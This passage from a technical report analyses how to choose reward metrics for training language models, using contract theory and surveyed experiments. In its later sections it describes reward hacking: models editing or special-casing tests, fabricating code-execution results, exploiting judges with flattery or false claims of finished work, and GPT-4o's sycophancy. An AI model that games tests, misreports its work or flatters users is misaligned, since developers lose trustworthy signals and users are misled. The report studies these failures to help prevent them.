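The derivation counts the penalty as a loss to the developer. This is reasonable if the penalty stands for things the developer values but can't measure, such as fluent writing or abilities that the metric doesn't test. If the penalty is only a technical safeguard, the developer might care only about the improvement.

Wang and colleagues take the second view and conclude that using the user's true values as the reward can be worse than using other rewards. In their example, the reference model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With λ = 1, using those values as the rewards raises neutral answers to 23%, for an average value of 1.23. Using rewards of 0 and 3 instead raises neutral answers to 69% and the average value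 to 1.69.

Subtracting the penalty reverses this, with the true values giving 1.16 and the exaggerated ones 0.69. When the penalty counts in full, no reward can do better than the true one, because tilting by the true reward maximizes the true value minus the penalty. With only two possible answers, exaggerating the reward is the same as making it stronger, since only the difference between the two rewards matters.

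Wang and colleagues prove that when there are more than two possible answers and rewards must lie between zero and some maximum, the best scheme gives the maximum to every response whose value is above the resulting model's average and zero to every response below it. They tested a practical version that steers a model while it generates text instead of training it. GPT-4 judged the results at least as good as those of competing methods in about 66% of comparisons.

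*Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026), a theoretical study of learning from noisy rewards, draws the same distinction. An algorithm that learns efficiently when performance is measured with the penalty included might not do so when it is measured by reward alone.

In the Gaussian illustration, the choice of metric doesn't depend on this question. Suppose the developer ignores the penalty but allows training only a fixed average KL divergence, κ. The best improvement is then

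√(2κ) × d′Gy / √(y′Gy + kσ²/n).

As long as d′Gy is positive, this ranks the metrics in the same order as before, but the gaps between them are smaller. In the first case, the judge is about five times as good as the checker instead of 24 times.

### Large changes

The Gaussian formula assumes that performance can rise indefinitely while its variance stays the same. Neither is true of a task that an assistant either passes or fails. If it passes 1% of the time, the variance is about 0.01, and the formula gives a KL divergence of 12.1 for raising the pass rate to 50%, but the actual figure is 1.6. Performance becomes easier to improve as the pass rate rises toward 50%, because successes and failures become more evenly mixed. At high pass rates, the formula's figure is too low. Raising the pass rate from 90% to 99% takes a KL divergence of 0.071, while the formula gives 0.045.

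Attempts can also fall into distinct groups. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) studies a case where outputs form two Gaussian clusters and a suitable reward makes the trained model match a chosen mixture of them exactly. Such training can change average performance by making one cluster more common. A single covariance matrix describes this change poorly when it is large.

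A tilt also can't produce an output that the reference model never produces, however good the metric is, because zero multiplied by any weight is still zero. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) uses the term *coverage* for the requirement that the reference model give enough probability to high-reward responses.

### Bias that every score shares

More samples average out noise but not bias. Suppose the judge in the example also gives higher grades to longer answers, though the developer doesn't care about length. Suppose too that length varies between attempts with a variance of 1. Length then acts as a third task with sensitivity 1 and weight zero. With equal weights on fixes and notes, the judge's figure falls from 0.24 to 0.125, and even unlimited samples would raise it only to 0.133.

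*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) gives a general expression for this kind of loss. If performance is measured as the true reward minus the penalty, the loss from training on the wrong reward is λ times the KL divergence between the resulting model and the one that the true reward would have produced. The expression doesn't include the number of samples.

A developer can detect such a bias if another metric doesn't share it. Wang and colleagues, for example, checked their method by steering with one reward model and scoring with a different one. But if every available judge favors long answers, they will all agree that the longer answers are better. The noise estimates will look fine too, because repeated readings of the same answer will give similar grades. The formula would then rank the candidates as if length were part of the objective. (A score that rises through behavior with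 no value at all is a more serious form of the same problem.)

### Abilities that change during training

The model of pay treats the agent's costs as fixed, but a covariance matrix measured at the start of training can soon be out of date. If the assistant's pass rate on a set of bugs rises from 50% to 95%, the variance falls from 0.25 to about 0.05, and a metric that was responsive at first becomes much less responsive. A metric for a skill that the assistant rarely showed at first can become more responsive. A developer who uses the formula would have to remeasure the covariances during training and perhaps change metrics.

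New abilities also bring new kinds of behavior, and a sample of earlier attempts contains no information about them. *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI* identifies this as a general weakness of applying such models to advanced systems, because nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take. An extensive search for the essay, which included asking several contract theorists, found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. The essay also warns that results in this literature depend heavily on the exact assumptions, so a conclusion from one model may not hold in another.

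## What have training experiments shown about accurate, noisy and responsive rewards?

Training experiments support several parts of the theory. A reward that ranks answers perfectly can still train a model slowly if it gives the model's usual answers nearly equal scores. Random errors in a reward mostly slow training, but errors the model can learn to trigger may ruin training. A proxy's correlation with the true objective on the model's own outputs is a good measure of congruence, though training can break that correlation if it changes the model a lot.

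There is much less evidence about tasks of unequal difficulty. None of the experiments below was designed to test Schnedler's result that the best metric gives extra weight to easy tasks. In the closest one, a natural way of measuring which tasks are easy to improve didn't work.

### Accurate rewards that train slowly

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs that it ranks in the same order as the true reward. Accuracy doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. If a reward model scores three very different bug fixes in the right order, at 0.501, 0.500 and 0.499, it is perfectly accurate, but training on those scores will hardly change the model being trained.

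In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied a second property, *reward variance*, which is how much the reward varies across a model's answers to the same prompt. They prove that training takes time at least proportional to 1/V^(1/3) to raise the average reward by a fixed amount, where V is the starting model's reward variance, averaged over the training prompts. Cutting V to an eighth therefore doubles the minimum time. The bound holds for both the true reward and the proxy used in training.

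A second theorem shows that, for any starting model, some perfectly accurate reward takes arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while some almost completely inaccurate reward produces it fairly quickly. The inaccurate reward gives a high score to one good answer that the model already produces occasionally, and it can rank nearly all other answers wrongly. The proof covers only a simplified model with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer.

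To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on prompts from the public UltraFeedback dataset. A strong reward model served as the true reward. They built five proxies that differed in how much of their training data came from Pythia's own answers. They made a sixth by compressing the true reward, which kept every ranking of the answers but reduced the differences between their scores. They put all the rewards on a common scale before comparing them.

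| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy, all data from the model's own answers | 0.630 | 66% |
| Proxy, half from its own answers | 0.555 | 64% |
| Proxy, none from its own answers | 0.314 | 59% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% |

The compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the data), training on a proxy worked better than training on the true reward. But with longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner with a proxy and sometimes fell.

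After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the model's own answers. Its correlation with an average of variance and accuracy was higher, at 0.94. These correlations come from only six reward models, one of which the researchers had designed to be accurate and slow, so the negative figure doesn't mean that accuracy is usually harmful.

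### Is reward variance the same as responsiveness?

Reward variance is closely related to the cost-adjusted signal-to-noise ratio. In the Gaussian illustration of the coding assistant, the reward variance of a noiseless metric is y′Gy, where G holds the variances and covariances of the assistant's performance on each task. This is proportional to y′K⁻¹y, the numerator of the ratio. Both are large when a metric responds to things that differ between the model's attempts.

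The experiment's result resembles the theory's prediction, but the harm has a different cause. In the theory, low responsiveness does harm because noise drowns out the signal. The proofs by Razin and colleagues assume that the algorithm knows the exact direction of improvement, so there is no sampling noise. There, a low-variance reward does harm by making each step small, so the model has not improved much when training stops.

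If the compressed reward were just the true reward multiplied by a small number, a developer could recover the true reward by dividing by that number. The theory of pay assumes that the employer makes this kind of correction by choosing the best incentive strength. At that strength, no proxy can beat a noiseless true reward if the true objective includes the penalty for leaving the reference model. The proxies' early lead therefore probably comes from differences in strength and limited training time. It still matters in practice because real training runs are short and developers seldom tune the strength separately for each candidate reward.

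Other results in the same work support the theory more directly. Thiele found that two agents with different abilities may need different metrics, and Razin and colleagues prove that two starting models may likewise need different rewards in training. The same reward can give widely different scores to one model's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. When they trained several Pythia and Llama models with four public reward models, the best reward model differed between language models.

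High reward variance didn't make up for inaccuracy, however. RM-Gemma-2B, one of the four reward models, had the highest reward variance for every starting model, and its own score rose the most. But the true reward didn't rise to match, because RM-Gemma-2B was inaccurate. This fits Budde's formula, in which a metric needs both congruence and a strong signal.

A reward's accuracy matters more when it is used to choose among answers than when it is used to train a model. If a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, a perfectly accurate reward is always the best choice, even if its scores differ only slightly.

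### Correlation with the true reward

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy as a reward that correlates with the true reward on the behavior of a base policy, the model before training on the proxy. They argue that designers already choose proxies this way. Someone who wants to reduce commuting times might reward the average speed of traffic, because faster traffic usually means shorter commutes when people drive normally.

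In the Gaussian illustration, this correlation has an exact counterpart in the theory. The true reward is d′x and a noiseless proxy is y′x, so the squared correlation between them is

r² = (d′Gy)² / ((d′Gd)(y′Gy)).

Since K⁻¹ is proportional to G, this equals Budde's generalized measure of congruence. (This identity is this report's own observation, not a result from either work.) A developer who can measure the true reward on a sample of the model's attempts can therefore estimate congruence, adjusted for difficulty, without working out a cost matrix.

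Noise lowers a reward's correlation with the objective. In the earlier example with equal weights on fixes and notes, the notes checker has a correlation of 0.20 with the objective. A single grade from the judge has a correlation of only 0.45, although the judge would be perfectly congruent without its noise. Training averages over many grades, so the judge is a far better reward than you would expect from a correlation of 0.45.

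Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the change in true reward:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)).

Each gain is measured in standard deviations of its own reward under the base policy. The χ² divergence measures change, as the KL divergence does, but it grows much faster when the new model does things the base policy rarely did. The bound shows how large a change one can make before the correlation no longer offers any protection.

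The table applies the bound to the Gaussian illustration, in which χ² equals exp(m²) − 1 when training raises the proxy by m standard deviations with the least possible change to the output distribution.

| Correlation, r | Proxy gain | Guaranteed true gain | True gain if performance stays Gaussian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 2 | −1.3 | 1.80 |
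| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.27 | 0.50 |

With a correlation of 0.9, raising the proxy by one standard deviation guarantees a gain in the true reward, but raising it by two does not. The true reward could still rise a lot at two standard deviations, as the last column shows, but only if the proxy and the objective stay related in the same way for behavior that the base policy rarely showed. With a correlation of 0.5, even raising the proxy by one standard deviation doesn't guarantee a gain.

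The researchers tested this in five settings. Four were simulations of traffic, a pandemic, insulin dosing for diabetes and a robot watering tomatoes. In the fifth, they trained a language model on a small reward model and used a larger reward model as the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, and higher is better.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Proxy, KL penalty on actions | Proxy, χ² penalty on situations and actions | Trained on true reward |
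|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not run |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but training on it without a penalty lowered the true reward in every setting. Training on the same proxies with a penalty on both the system's actions and the situations it gets into beat the base policy in every setting. Penalizing situations makes no difference for a language model answering a single prompt, so the χ² penalty in that row applies only to the answers.

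This supports the view that the theory's congruence measure describes small changes well and large ones badly. The figures with a penalty are somewhat optimistic because they use the penalty strength that worked best in each case, which would be harder to pick for a developer who can't observe the true reward. The experiments also don't vary noise, so they don't test the second fraction in Budde's formula.

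### False positives and false negatives

When a reward is simply pass or fail, it can go wrong in two ways. A false positive passes a wrong answer and a false negative fails a correct one. If these happen at random, at fixed rates, the expected score of a correct answer exceeds that of a wrong one by

J = 1 − false positive rate − false negative rate.

In the theory's terms, J is the metric's sensitivity to correctness. It is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for a coin toss.

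Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyzed GRPO, a common training algorithm that scores several attempts at the same problem and reinforces those that beat the group's average. Their mathematical model predicts that training succeeds whenever J is positive, though more slowly when J is small, and makes the system worse when J is negative. They tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly flipping the unit tests' verdicts. Each figure is an average of five runs, and Qwen solved about 12.8% of the test problems before training.

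| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The order is as predicted. The runs were too short to show whether training on the noisy rewards would eventually match training on the clean one. The runs also had no penalty for moving away from the reference model. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that, with such a penalty, a lower J leaves the system permanently worse.

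The two rows with a J of 0.3 are the most relevant to choosing a metric. Both rewards have the same sensitivity, but false positives did more harm than false negatives. The signal-to-noise ratio can explain this. An error rate of 70% gives the scores of the affected answers a variance of 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. False positives affect only wrong attempts, which make up about 87% of the total at the start, so the noise variance averaged over all attempts is about 0.18. False negatives affect only the 13% of attempts that are correct, so the average is about 0.03.

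By the same calculation, false negatives should do more harm than false positives once the model solves more than half of the problems. The late-training formulas of Rad and colleagues are consistent with this. In them, the share of wrong answers falls roughly with the square of time when there are no false negatives, but only in proportion to time when there are some. Their experiment ended long before the model solved half of the problems, so false positives may be worse mainly on hard problems.

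*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on faulty rewards, finds that models often tolerate random errors well. Ang Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with the rewards inverted for 40% of the questions, and its score on a set of math problems still rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 76% under correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were inverted, which J alone can't explain.

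According to Gupta and Joshi, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its score on the same set of problems by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. This contradicts the theory, which predicts no gain because random rewards carry no information. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse when trained on random rewards. Researchers disagree about why the Qwen model improved. The training algorithm may strengthen habits the model already had, or the model may have seen the problems before, since it could reconstruct more than half of them from the first 60% of the text. Either explanation could also affect the other results, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

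### Errors that depend on the answer

Real checkers make systematic mistakes, such as rejecting a correct answer because of its format or accepting a wrong one because it contains a persuasive phrase. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, added such errors to a perfect checker for sums of decimal numbers. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, which solved about 20% of the problems before training and about 90% after training with the perfect checker.

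Consistent false negatives only delayed training. When the checker rejected every answer in English, the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. But consistent false positives did lasting harm. When the checker passed any answer containing the word "Certainly", performance stalled below its normal level. When the word was "python", performance fell almost to zero, because the model learned to write out code and then make up the result of running it.

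The difference between the two words is good evidence for the theory's account of interactions. A trigger word is like an extra task with no value to the developer. The theory predicts that rewarding the word does less damage if attempts containing it tend to be correct, and more if they tend to be wrong. To check this, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many three-token phrases and measured how good the answers containing each phrase were before training. Rewarding common phrases led to collapse when they were associated with bad answers, and usually to a plateau when they were associated with good ones.

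Rare phrases that went with bad answers became rarer and had no effect on the outcome. This supports the idea that difficulty is inverse variance, since training can do little with behavior that hardly ever occurs. Rare phrases that went with good answers did spread, along with the good answers. The task was simple arithmetic and the researchers designed the errors themselves, so these effects could be much larger or smaller with real checkers.

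A checker's overall error rate poorly predicted how well training went. In one test, the checker accepted answers close to the correct number on either side. In another, it accepted close answers on only one side, so it made fewer mistakes at first, but training went worse, apparently because the model learned to guess consistently too high or too low.

Weak unit tests may be less dangerous than this suggests. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) puts ordinary weak suites well inside the region where J is positive, and found that three unrelated models produced the same typical wrong programs before any training. Gupta and Joshi summarize a study in which leaky tests inflated the training reward but left accuracy on new problems unchanged, and the share of false positives didn't grow over 800 steps. The number of wrong programs the tests accept at the start seems to matter less than whether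 a model can learn to produce more of them.

### Exact checks against judges and rubrics

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared an exact checker with a model judge, each used as the only source of reward. They trained four models on math problems and tested them on six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Exact checker | Model judge |
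|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% |

The checker did better with every model. Gupta and Joshi take error rates for one of the benchmarks from the same study. The rule-based checker failed 10.4% of correct answers and passed no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A model verifier failed 16.2% of correct answers and passed 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of about 0.50. If the judge used in training made similar errors, the theory predicts this ranking. But random errors at those rates wouldn't explain why the Llama model ended up worse than it started, so the judge's mistakes probably followed a pattern.

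Only the final answer counted in this comparison, so it wasn't a fair test of a broad metric against a narrow one. The judge was noisy, and there was no additional task for it to cover that could make up for the noise. Using the judge's grade for the coding assistant would be similar if the developer cared only about fixes and the notes didn't help with them.

Cai and colleagues also tried to correct for the errors. Rescaling the rewards would have no effect under GRPO, because the algorithm already rescales every group of scores, so they adjusted the size of the training updates after that step. When they made the error rate depend on the format of the answer, training without a correction lowered the smallest Qwen model's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with their two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. Egashira and colleagues say the correction effectively changes the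 learning rate. If they are right, part of the damage usually blamed on noise comes from using the wrong learning rate, which a developer can fix without a better metric.

Rubrics extend reinforcement learning to work that no program can check. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) has a model write weighted criteria for each question, sorted into essential, important and optional points and common pitfalls. A developer who sets these weights directly chooses the metric's sensitivities. The categories are based on importance, so they are meant to achieve congruence, and they don't account for how easily the model being trained could improve on a criterion. Schnedler's tilt would lower the weight of an essential but hard criterion when the judge is noisy.

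The survey by Gupta and Joshi includes a study in which a weak judge applied rubrics to medical answers. During training, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't actually meet grew from 39% to 65%. This share showed no such trend with a strong judge, but other judges who compared answers without a rubric preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. The strong judge made fewer errors in applying the rubric, but the rubric itself left out or misjudged what made an answer good. This is what one would expect if congruence and noise multiply.

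Accuracy again did not reliably predict training results. In another study from the survey, a judge that worked through a checklist was less accurate on a standard benchmark than specialized reward models, but training with it produced better models. A checker called xVerify, which was far more accurate than a common rule-based checker, improved training results by only 0.8 points.

Developers can sometimes use different kinds of reward for different problems. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes an experiment that used exact checks for problems with a definite answer and rubrics for open-ended questions. The mixture did better than either reward alone, presumably because each covered problems that the other couldn't score well.

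### Do tasks with larger gradients gain more?

When a developer trains one model on several tasks, each task produces a *gradient*, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters to raise the reward on that task. The longer the gradient, the more a small adjustment in that direction should raise the reward. Gradient length therefore seems like a convenient measure of which tasks are easy to improve.

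Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025), in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*, tested whether it is. They trained two Qwen models and a Llama model on a mixture of programming, mathematics, the number puzzle Countdown and questions about financial reports. They also trained the models on three math datasets of different difficulty. Each task was equally likely to appear in training.

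With Qwen2.5-7B, the squared gradient for programming was up to 15 times as large as for mathematics, but programming had some of the smallest gains in reward. Among the math datasets, basic arithmetic had squared gradients up to 33 times as large as those of the others, but its reward mostly stopped rising after the early part of training. Reward levels and the length of prompts or answers didn't explain the differences.

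The researchers then trained more on the tasks with the largest gradients, while keeping every task at at least 10% of the mixture. The table shows average test accuracy.

| Model | Mixed tasks, equal shares | Mixed tasks, shares by gradient | Math tasks, equal shares | Math tasks, shares by gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 52.4% | 50.5% | 63.3% | 64.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 46.6% | 46.1% | 55.6% | 55.2% |
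| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.0% | 60.5% | 69.7% | 66.0% |

Equal shares did better in five of the six comparisons. Some tasks with large gradients improved a little, such as programming with the larger Qwen model, which rose from 49.2% to 50.7%. But Countdown fell from 59% to 53% with the same model. Some of the differences are small enough to be due to chance, and Wu and colleagues claim only that gradient size is not a reliable sign of how much a task will gain.

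This result contradicts the use of gradient length as a measure of ease. The advice to favor easy tasks can still hold, because Schnedler's result concerns the weight of each task in a noisy score, whereas this experiment changed how often the model practiced each task. Arithmetic is also "easy" only in the everyday sense. The larger Qwen model answered 99% of the arithmetic questions correctly after training, so further improvement would count as difficult in the Gaussian illustration.

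A direct test of the tilt toward the easier task would train copies of one model on a single score that covers two tasks. Every copy would have the same noise and signal-to-noise ratio, and only the weight on the easier task would change. The theory predicts that the best weight on the easier task rises as the noise increases, and moves back toward the developer's own weight as the number of scored attempts grows.

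## What happens when the easiest way to raise the score has no value?

The best metric gives no positive weight to worthless behavior, however easy, unless that behavior makes useful work easier. But a metric used in practice may reward worthless behavior without the developer noticing, and even a slight reward can eliminate most of the metric's value if the behavior is easy enough.

*Gaming* here means raising the score through behavior that is worthless or harmful to the developer. Researchers often call it reward hacking.

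### Gaming as one more task

Schnedler's formula favors easy tasks by dividing their value by a smaller number. Gaming has no value, so its weight stays zero however easy it is. If gaming does harm, or merely takes effort away from useful work, its best weight is negative, so the metric should deduct points for it. Gaming should get a positive weight only if it makes useful work easier, as notes did in Budde's example.

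Real metrics seldom have exactly the right sensitivities. Suppose the developer of the coding assistant values only fixes. One unit of fixes raises the test suite's score by 1, and one unit of gaming raises it by a small amount, g. Gaming is 100 times as easy as fixing, and the score has no noise. By Budde's formula, the suite yields 1/(1 + 100g²) of the first-best surplus.

| Sensitivity to gaming, g | Ordinary squared cosine with the objective | Share of first-best surplus |
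|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.99% | 99% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 99% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 92% | 10% |

When g is 0.1, the suite is almost perfectly congruent by the ordinary measure, but using it loses half of the surplus. The assistant does ten units of gaming for each unit of fixes, and half of the increase in its score comes from gaming.

The problem is much worse if gaming does harm. With g still at 0.1, if each unit of gaming reduces the developer's payoff by 0.05, the surplus falls to an eighth of what a suite that nobody could game would yield. If the reduction is 0.1 or more per unit, the developer does best not to use the suite.

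A metric that is easy to game also looks more responsive. In the same example, gaming doubles the cost-adjusted signal-to-noise ratio because the assistant can now raise the score with little effort. The surplus still falls, because the loss of congruence always outweighs the gain in responsiveness when the extra behavior is worthless. A developer who picked the reward with the highest variance could therefore pick the one that is easiest to game.

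Attempts sampled before training may not reveal the problem. If the assistant hardly ever games the tests at first, the score will correlate well with the quality of its fixes. In the Gaussian illustration, rare behavior counts as difficult because it has little variance, but it gets easier to reinforce as it becomes more common.

### Tests and judges leave different openings

A test suite accepts anything that produces the expected results. An assistant could write code that handles only the cases the tests check, or interfere with the tests themselves. There are few such exploits, but one that works can raise the score every time because the suite has so little noise.

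Hiding the tests from models prevents many ways of raising the score without doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) found that this reduced successful gaming to nearly zero, but models also solved fewer of the original, legitimate tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored legitimate performance and stopped gaming by editing them, but did not stop other kinds of gaming.

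A model can exploit a judge in more ways because the judge responds to everything in the answer, including confidence, flattery and false claims that the work is finished. Each effect may be too small for a developer to notice in a handful of grades, but training can still teach the model to exploit it.

A judge can also check whether a system gamed the tests. In experiments by Zhong and colleagues, model judges caught 86–89% of gaming on short programming problems but only 42–65% on larger software projects.

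A metric that rewards a step toward the goal can also create this problem. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. The final goal is very valuable, but after reaching it, the system has to spend a long time in a neutral state before it can try again. The intermediate step has a slightly negative true value. If the proxy gives that step a twentieth of the final goal's reward, the policy that scores highest on the proxy stays at the intermediate step forever, which produces the worst possible true result.

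This limits Budde's case for rewarding notes that have no value of their own. That case assumes that more notes always make further fixes easier. An assistant that could get credit for notes on a bug it never fixed would be closer to the three-state example.

### Goodhart's law

Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control. The better-known version, that a measure stops being good when it becomes a target, came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen.

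- **Regressional:** Choosing the highest score also selects for luck. If the developer keeps the best-graded of many fixes, some of its lead is probably noise.
- **Extremal:** The score tracks the goal in ordinary cases but not in extreme ones. Slightly longer notes may be more useful, but twenty pages of notes on a one-line bug are not.
- **Causal:** Someone changes the score without changing what it is supposed to indicate. Passing tests usually mean working code, but not after someone has edited the tests.
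- **Adversarial:** An agent with different goals exploits the metric.

More scored attempts reduce the first problem, and keeping the model close to its reference model reduces the second. Neither removes a loophole that the model already uses. Whether gaming in training is causal or adversarial depends partly on whether one thinks the model has goals, but the calculation above doesn't depend on the answer, since gaming can spread simply because it raises the reward.

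### When further optimization stops helping

In the standard experiment on over-optimization, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, 2022). They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices and then optimized a language model against each proxy. The proxy's score kept rising, while the larger reward model's score rose at first and then fell.

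When they generated many answers and kept the one the proxy liked best, the large model's score closely followed the formula

d(α − βd),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and α and β depend on the proxy. The first term is the benefit of optimizing, and the second is the growing damage from the proxy's errors. The score peaks at d = α/2β and is back where it started at twice that distance. Larger proxies did better. The "true" reward was itself a model, however, so the experiment measured disagreement between two models and not harm to anyone. Laidlaw and colleagues later also saw the true reward fall when they trained a language model on a proxy without a penalty.

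El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, show that the outcome depends on how often the proxy makes very large errors. They model the score as the true goal plus an independent error, then select for ever higher scores. If the errors are normally distributed, the correlation between score and goal among the top candidates shrinks to zero, but extremely slowly, and selecting for higher scores keeps helping. If the goal has an upper limit and large errors follow a power law, which makes them much more common, the correlation can become negative, so that candidates with higher scores tend to be worse.

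In that second case, a high overall correlation offers little protection. By their rough rule, a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 is safe only for choosing the top 14% of candidates, and choosing the top 1% safely would require 0.99995. An undiscovered way to game a test suite resembles this kind of error because it affects very few attempts but makes a large difference to those few.

### When user feedback rewarded flattery

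OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on April 25, 2025. It began to withdraw the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

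This could happen if, for example, the main reward deducts 0.2 for each unit of flattery and the user ratings add 0.3. The total reward then rises by 0.1 per unit. In the example above, where gaming was 100 times as easy as useful work, a reward of 0.1 per unit was enough to waste half of the surplus.

Each signal might have seemed reasonable on its own, since users' ratings contain information about what they find helpful. OpenAI's automated evaluations and user trials looked good before the release, although some expert testers thought the model's manner was slightly off. None of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on the release measured sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes, so its explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

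### Objectives that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a theoretical model in which the developer values all L attributes of the world, but the proxy covers only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum below which it can't fall. The system keeps raising the proxy's value for as long as it can.

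Their first theorem shows that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum, because the system can raise the proxy a little more by taking resources from any omitted attribute still above its minimum.

Their second theorem shows that optimizing any incomplete proxy will eventually reduce utility to or below any given level, however low, if two conditions hold.

1. The feasible states that are at least as good as any given level form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to something either impossible or undesirable. Diminishing returns in every attribute are the typical reason.
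2. At least one omitted attribute has a low enough minimum.

The second condition matters a lot. Suppose the assistant's quality on fixes, f, and on notes, n, must satisfy eᶠ + eⁿ ≤ 2, and the developer values f + n. The best choice is f = n = 0, which gives a total of 0. Maximizing a proxy that measures only fixes pushes n to its minimum, yet f can never exceed 0.69. If n can't fall below −0.2, the total is −0.03, a small loss. If the minimum is −1, the total is −0.51, and if it is −5, the total is −4.31.

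Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to keep the system from changing attributes the proxy omits, so that any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain. This is hard without a full list of those attributes, though a minimum score on a neglected task (a guardrail metric) is a partial substitute. The second is to keep updating the proxy so that it covers whatever is currently most valuable relative to the resources it uses. This guarantees improvement for a while if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to react.

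### Predicting which tasks a metric distorts

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, by Jiacheng Wang and Jinbin Huang, tries to predict how much a given metric will distort each aspect of quality. The model assumes that quality has several aspects, that the evaluation covers only some of them, that the system responds to the evaluation, and that its resources are limited. A share m of its behavior follows the evaluation's weights, r, and the rest follows the developer's weights, w. The *distortion index* for an aspect is

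D = m(r/w) + (1 − m)

if the evaluation covers it, and 1 − m if it doesn't.

Aspects that the evaluation omits always have the lowest index, and the system puts less effort into them than the developer wants. Wang and Huang suggest that developers calculate the index before release by measuring how a reward model's output changes with each aspect and asking experts for the developer's weights.

They also claim that, when effort is equally productive on every aspect, a higher index means more effort, and an index above 1 means more effort than is ideal. They add in a remark that this ranking can fail when productivity differs. That is a serious limitation, because some aspects are nearly always easier to improve than others.

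The claims can fail even when productivity is equal. Effort depends on the index multiplied by the developer's weight, so the ranking is reliable only if the developer values every aspect equally. The second claim can fail even then. For example, if fixes, tone and notes are equally valuable, quality is the square root of effort, and the indices are 1.2, 3 and 0.5, each should ideally get a third of the effort, but in the model tone gets 84%, fixes 13% and notes 2%. Fixes get far too little effort despite an index above 1, because tone's is much higher.

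The index also doesn't cover gaming in the strict sense, because it divides by w, which is zero for worthless behavior. Wang and Huang mention sycophancy and excessive length as examples that fit their theory, but they ran no experiments and left testing to future work.

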